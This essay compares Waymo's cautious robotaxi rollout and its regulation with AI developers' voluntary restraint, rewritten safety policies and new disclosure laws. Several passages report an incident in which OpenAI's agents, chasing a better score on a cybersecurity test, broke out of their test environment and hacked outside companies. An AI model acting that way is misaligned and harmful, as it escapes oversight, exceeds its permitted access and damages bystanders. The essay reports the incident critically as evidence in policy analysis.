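The conclusion depends on strong forms of all three premises. A slow rollout doesn't show care if the product doesn't work, and much of Waymo's delay in Phoenix came from cars that were not good enough. Care from within must also be care that would continue if nobody could punish the company, because the threat of losing a permit can't restrain a developer that doesn't need one. Waymo has always operated where regulators could punish it, even in Arizona, where a friendly governor suspended Uber's testing eight days after a death.

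The argument also generalizes from one company to a whole industry. Waymo's example can show that a company is able to restrain itself, but the conclusion requires every developer of a dangerous model to do so. Uber hoped for the same profits as Waymo and tested under the same state orders, but had no safety department. If five developers each had an independent 90% chance of being careful enough, the chance that all five would be is only 59%. Their decisions are not in fact independent, since each developer watches what the others release.

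### Culture, competition or regulation

In a January 2024 Bloomberg column, reprinted by Advisor Perspectives (2024), Dave Lee wrote that Waymo's lead over its rivals should teach AI companies that "a little caution can pay off". He credits Waymo's culture, saying the company would build a fully self-driving car or nothing and stayed patient when investors asked why it wasn't far ahead. But Waymo could afford to be patient because Alphabet was funding it.

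Lee also applied the lesson to Google, which critics were calling too slow in AI, although by then Google had already hurried to release a chatbot. It announced LaMDA, a conversational model, in May 2021 but offered the public only limited trials. After OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, Google took less than four months to open its own chatbot, Bard. Alphabet, which owned both Google and Waymo throughout, was therefore less patient with chatbots than with cars. Bard could do little serious harm, and releasing it may have been reasonable, but the timing seems to owe more to competition from OpenAI than to any new finding about safety.

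The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give most of the credit to competition. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare Waymo, Cruise, Tesla and Uber and find that the safer companies did better commercially. They think safety was part of the reason. They also think regulation played "a small but helpful role", mostly through the constant threat of losing a licence.

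It is hard to separate Waymo's own choice from the regulators' constraint. The main example given of the market rewarding safety is Cruise, which reportedly fell behind Waymo largely because it lost its licence, but riders had not abandoned Cruise for a safer competitor. Four companies are also a very small sample for a correlation, and Waymo may have been both safer and more successful because it started earlier and had more money.

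Narayanan and Kapoor want rules for each field in which people use AI, with much less attention to how companies build models, because they expect most harm to come from deployment. They describe races to the bottom on safety as historically very common, citing steamboats, mines and meatpacking, and they expect such a race to stop once regulation makes companies bear the consequences of their own carelessness.

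An incident in July 2026 counts against that expectation. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI's AI agents, trying to get a better score on a cybersecurity test, broke out of their closed test environment, got online and hacked Hugging Face, Modal Labs and perhaps other companies. This happened during a test, so rules on using AI in hospitals or banks would not have applied.

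In *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* (IEEE Spectrum, 2023), Missy Cummings, an engineer and former safety adviser to NHTSA, predicts that without enough regulation and clear standards, companies will cut corners to get to market quickly. She wants agencies to define operating boundaries for AI systems and issue permits, though she opposes a ban or a pause. She would also question how careful Waymo was, since she reports that its cars had caused emergency crews problems similar to Cruise's. Most of her examples come from Cruise, Tesla and smaller companies, so they are better evidence that some companies cut corners than that all of them will.

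Cummings compares self-driving cars with chatbots because both rely on statistical guesses. In Physics Today's *Q&A* (2026), she adds that a language model may answer the same question differently each time, and that people in medicine, transport and defence underestimate how often it will be wrong. Scientific American's *We Need Smarter Driverless Vehicle Regulations* instead stresses that driving software endangers everyone who shares the road, while language models turn words into sentences. That contrast has weakened now that language models also operate computers. Hugging Face and Modal Labs were bystanders to OpenAI's test, much as a pedestrian is to a robotaxi ride.

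### Models that developers held back

AI developers have sometimes withheld models that they could legally have released. In February 2019 OpenAI held back the largest version of GPT-2, a text generator, fearing its use for disinformation and other abuse. It released the model that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Anthropic finished training the first version of its model Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research instead of selling it. It began to offer Claude more widely in 2023, explaining that the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. This would be consistent with an aim of not speeding up a race, but it means the restraint lasted only until competitors caught up.

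Project Glasswing is a stronger example of a developer holding back. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. Through Glasswing, the company gave access to selected organisations, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google and Microsoft, so they could fix important software before attackers had comparable tools.

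No authority had ordered this, and the model plainly worked, so Glasswing resembles Google's abandoned freeway feature more than Waymo's missed launch in Phoenix. Other motives may have contributed. Large models are expensive to run, so a shortage of computing power could have limited the release, much as a shortage of cars may have lengthened Waymo's waiting list. Anthropic could also expect lawsuits and unfavorable laws if criminals used its newest product to shut down a hospital.

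Withholding a model to give defenders more time helps only if they use that time. Infosecurity Magazine reported in November 2026 that the security firm VulnCheck had examined Anthropic's public ledger of flaws found with AI and counted 217 marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers. Anthropic can choose how long to withhold a model, but the time defenders have also depends on when somebody else releases one that is as good at hacking.

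Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the July break-ins had forced the company to pause training its models, Axios reported. The pause resembles Waymo's freeway stop in May 2026, because both companies acted after an alarming failure and without a known order to do so. Each could also decide when to resume, and Waymo's judgment about that later proved too optimistic.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that Anthropic has many times given up revenue or a large part of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. Outsiders can check few of these decisions, just as they cannot list the launches that Waymo's Safety Board has refused.

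### Promises that developers rewrote

Some AI developers publish the conditions under which they would stop, while Waymo keeps its conditions private. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, both from 2023, describe levels of dangerous capability, such as the ability to help somebody make a biological weapon, and the safeguards the company must have in place at each level. Both companies have since revised these documents, and readers can compare the versions line by line.

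In the first version of its policy, from September 2023, Anthropic committed to pause training or delay releases whenever its models became too capable for its safety measures. The policy allowed the company to loosen these limits in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state about to cause a global catastrophe with AI, but not because of ordinary competition.

Anthropic dropped that unconditional promise in the third version of its policy, from February 2026. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and some of the most demanding measures are now only industry recommendations. Anthropic argued that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the world might be less safe. It also took on new duties, including regular public reports on its models' risks.

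OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, graded the risk that remained after safeguards. The company could not release a model whose remaining risk was "high", and could not continue developing one whose remaining risk was "critical". Under the April 2025 version, OpenAI may release a model with "high" capability once its safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm. The practical difference may be small, even though the newer rule sounds looser, because the earlier grades also took safeguards into account.

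The larger change was a new clause that lets OpenAI adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks in the world have really changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and conclude, by its own assessment, that the adjustment does not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm.

A company can have good reasons to revise such a policy. Anthropic wrote its first version when researchers had few ways to measure the dangers, and a fixed rule based on a bad measurement could stop a harmless model or let through a harmful one. Waymo presumably revises its targets too, but nobody outside the company can see this. Even so, both AI companies weakened their promises to hold back whatever competitors do, and the argument from Waymo depends most on those promises. They could do this without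 asking anyone, whereas a robotaxi company that wants to drive beyond its approved domain in California has to apply to the DMV.

Some employees have concluded that AI companies are not careful enough. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter. By early October, David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also left and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary. Two resignations are weak evidence of what the thousands of remaining employees think. But Robinson's criticism deserves more weight than most because outsiders rely on OpenAI's safety reports to judge how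 careful the company is.

### Developers who ask for limits

More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including senior executives, signed the statement "Pacing the Frontier", published on July 28, 2026. They asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development in case that becomes necessary, but did not ask for an immediate slowdown (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Their request for government help suggests that AI developers are not confident in their own restraint. OpenAI supported the effort as a company and said it expected that the world might one day need to pace AI's advance, in a statement reproduced in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

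Axios describes AI developers' situation as a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two developers would both prefer that each spend three extra months on safety tests. If only one waits, it loses customers to the other. Each does better by going ahead whatever the other does, so neither waits. Developers may therefore be sincere about safety and still not slow down. Waymo faced a milder version. When Cruise started driverless rides in San Francisco first, Waymo lost some publicity but could still catch up, and California removed Cruise from the road soon afterwards.

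Amodei argues that competition can also improve safety, through a "Race to the Top". When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. After a few such messages, he says, the other companies nearly always take more interest in the practice. This is plausible for practices that are fairly easy to copy, such as publishing a risk report. It should work less well for waiting, since a company that waits gives up the lead that makes others want to imitate it. Amodei acknowledges that the strategy works best for the leading company, but that being ahead also speeds up the field.

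Amodei no longer thinks that example is enough. In November 2026 he outlined a federal law that would include risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside the companies, limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and powers to control the pace of frontier AI development. The government could block risky training, and a developer would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. Anthropic has already begun working with embedded evaluators, who have access similar to an employee's.

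Parekh (2026) notes in *AI*, a commentary on the essay, that Anthropic also applies a speed limit to itself, but one of 14 days. Amodei proposes a wait four to six times as long for everyone. He may regard 14 days as a first step, and he may be unsure of the right number. But the prisoner's dilemma predicts this difference. A developer that takes the danger seriously, and says so more often than most, imposes on itself only a fraction of the delay it recommends. A legal requirement of 60 days would make Anthropic wait longer than it now chooses to.

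Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that the proposal has been poorly received outside Anthropic. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called it "regulatory capture", meaning that a company shapes the rules to suit itself and burden its competitors. The suspicion is reasonable, and it applies to Waymo too. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Srikanth Thirumalai, the Waymo vice president in charge of onboard software, said that deploying self-driving cars safely at scale takes more than better AI. He may be right, but if lawmakers believe him, newer competitors will need more time and money to get their cars on the road.

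The rules in Amodei's plan differ in which companies they would burden most. Audits and risk assessments cost a large company relatively little but could be a heavy burden on a small one. The waiting period would mainly affect the few companies with the strongest models, including Anthropic, so it is hard to see it as a trick against weaker rivals.

Another objection is that a domestic permit could slow only the AI developers subject to it, and not those abroad. California's DMV does not have this problem, because every company that wants to drive in San Francisco must follow its rules. But a model trained in another country can reach American users, or be used to attack American computers, without anyone's permission. Parekh describes Amodei and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, as having been on opposite sides all year about China and open-source AI.

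### Duties to disclose and powers to refuse

Laws on advanced AI now exist, but having to tell the authorities about a model is very different from needing their consent. *Certified Safe* (2024) proposes that developers of the largest models should need a regulator's approval before a large training run and again before release. This would resemble the California DMV's permits more closely than any requirement AI developers face today.

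California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Large developers must write and publish their own safety framework, follow it, and report serious incidents to the state. If they materially change the framework, they must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) explains that the law lets companies design their own risk management, while public bodies check their claims. The state can seek up to $1 million for a violation. By comparison, NHTSA could fine Waymo about $139 million for failing to answer its questions about school buses.

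New York and Illinois have followed California with laws that AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

Under the European Union's AI Act, developers of general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk" don't need approval before release, but they must notify the European Commission, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. The law presumes a systemic risk for any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine these developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and to make them restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Much like NHTSA with Waymo, the Commission has no say over the launch but considerable power afterwards.

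The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on September 29, 2026, is voluntary. Its six signatories are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *AISN #83*, 2026). The companies promised internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Reuters reported that the companies have since agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December. The White House is considering whether to make the framework binding, according to *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (Open Magazine, 2026).

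| Arrangement | What the developer does | Can an authority refuse a release? | What can it do afterwards? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Publishes and follows its own safety framework, reports serious incidents | No | Seek fines |
| EU AI Act | Notifies the Commission, assesses and reduces risks, reports serious incidents | No | Fine the developer, restrict or recall the model |
| White House accord | Sets up internal controls, audits and board oversight | No | Nothing, while the accord is voluntary |
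| California's driverless permits, for comparison | Applies, certifies its cars, tests for a minimum distance | Yes | Restrict, suspend or revoke the permit |

Audits will help only with what the auditors examine. TÜV SÜD's audits of Waymo examined its procedures but not how strict its targets were. An auditor hired under the accord could likewise confirm that a developer follows its policy, even if the developer has just loosened that policy.

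Disclosure could still lead to stronger control later. In 2023 San Francisco had little more than anecdotes about blocked streets to show the CPUC, because companies did not have to report blockages. Ziosi and colleagues describe SB 53 as a way to avoid that problem by collecting evidence about AI's risks before lawmakers decide what else to require. The difficulty is that writing rules takes time, while AI advances quickly. California took 20 months to finalize its first draft of the 2026 driverless rules. Amodei observes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that in only four years AI models went from struggling with a single line of code to doing most of the programming at the leading AI companies.

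The speed of AI development is one argument against requiring permits. The CPUC took 198 days to approve Waymo's latest expansion. If an AI regulator took as long, it might be reviewing a model that the developer had already replaced, and users would go without any benefits from the model in the meantime. Whether AI should need outside approval therefore depends partly on whether an agency could decide quickly and competently, and Waymo's history offers little evidence about that.

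### What a careless company stands to lose

Whenever Waymo's engineers make its cars safer, they also improve the product, because passengers want a safe ride. Safety and product quality overlap less for AI models. Customers care whether a coding assistant deletes their files, but the assistant works just as well for them if it would also help a stranger hack a water company. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) similarly argues that customers find it hard to judge how safe an AI system is and may care more about features and performance. A developer can therefore have a very profitable product, and be tempted to sell it, before its safety work is finished. Waymo had less of this temptation in 2018, because a car that still needed an employee behind the wheel saved no money on drivers.

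Driving accidents are also easy to see and trace. A robotaxi in a closed lane has its owner's name on the door and cameras on the roof, and bystanders film it. Narayanan and Kapoor think this is one reason safety benefited companies in transport but not in social media, where researchers still dispute how much harm the companies' algorithms have done. AI may resemble either industry. They give the example of an attacker who uses a model to write a persuasive email. The request looks like ordinary marketing, and only the attacker knows that it is part of a fraud. Afterwards, the victim has no easy way to find out whether a model wrote the message, or which one. The July break-ins, however, were traceable, and OpenAI disclosed them itself.

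When harm is hard to trace, it is also hard to make the developer pay. Waymo owns its cars and runs the service, so it is usually clear whom to sue, and California requires $5 million in insurance or a bond. An AI developer can blame the customer who gave the instruction or the company that built a product on the model. *The AI Risk Spectrum* contrasts AI with the drug industry, where companies compete fiercely but rarely lower safety standards to get ahead. A drug maker that neglects safety risks rejection by the regulator, huge claims for damages, and doctors who stop prescribing its products. For AI, little or no approval is required, and liability law is underdeveloped.

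A single crash led to the end of Uber's testing in Arizona, and Cruise lost its permits over another. AI developers have less reason to fear that one failure will shut them down. Ten weeks after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had hacked two companies, it was one of the six signatories at the White House. The comparison with Cruise is not quite fair, because the break-ins are not known to have injured anyone and California accused Cruise of hiding part of what happened. But even if OpenAI had behaved as badly, it would have had no permit for an American agency to revoke.

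AI developers have a reason for caution that Waymo lacks. If they are right that AI could cause a global catastrophe, they and their families would be among the victims, and no profit would make up for that. This should make them more careful than a taxi company. But the motive is much weaker for a developer that believes a rival will build the same system anyway and that holding back would only change who builds it first.

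Waymo could also recover from its mistakes. It returned to the freeway too early twice in 2026, which injured nobody but led to a recall and some lost revenue, and it could order the cars back to the depot within hours. A developer that misjudges a model capable of attacking computer networks may cause far more damage before it notices. If it has published the model for anyone to download, it can't retrieve the copies.
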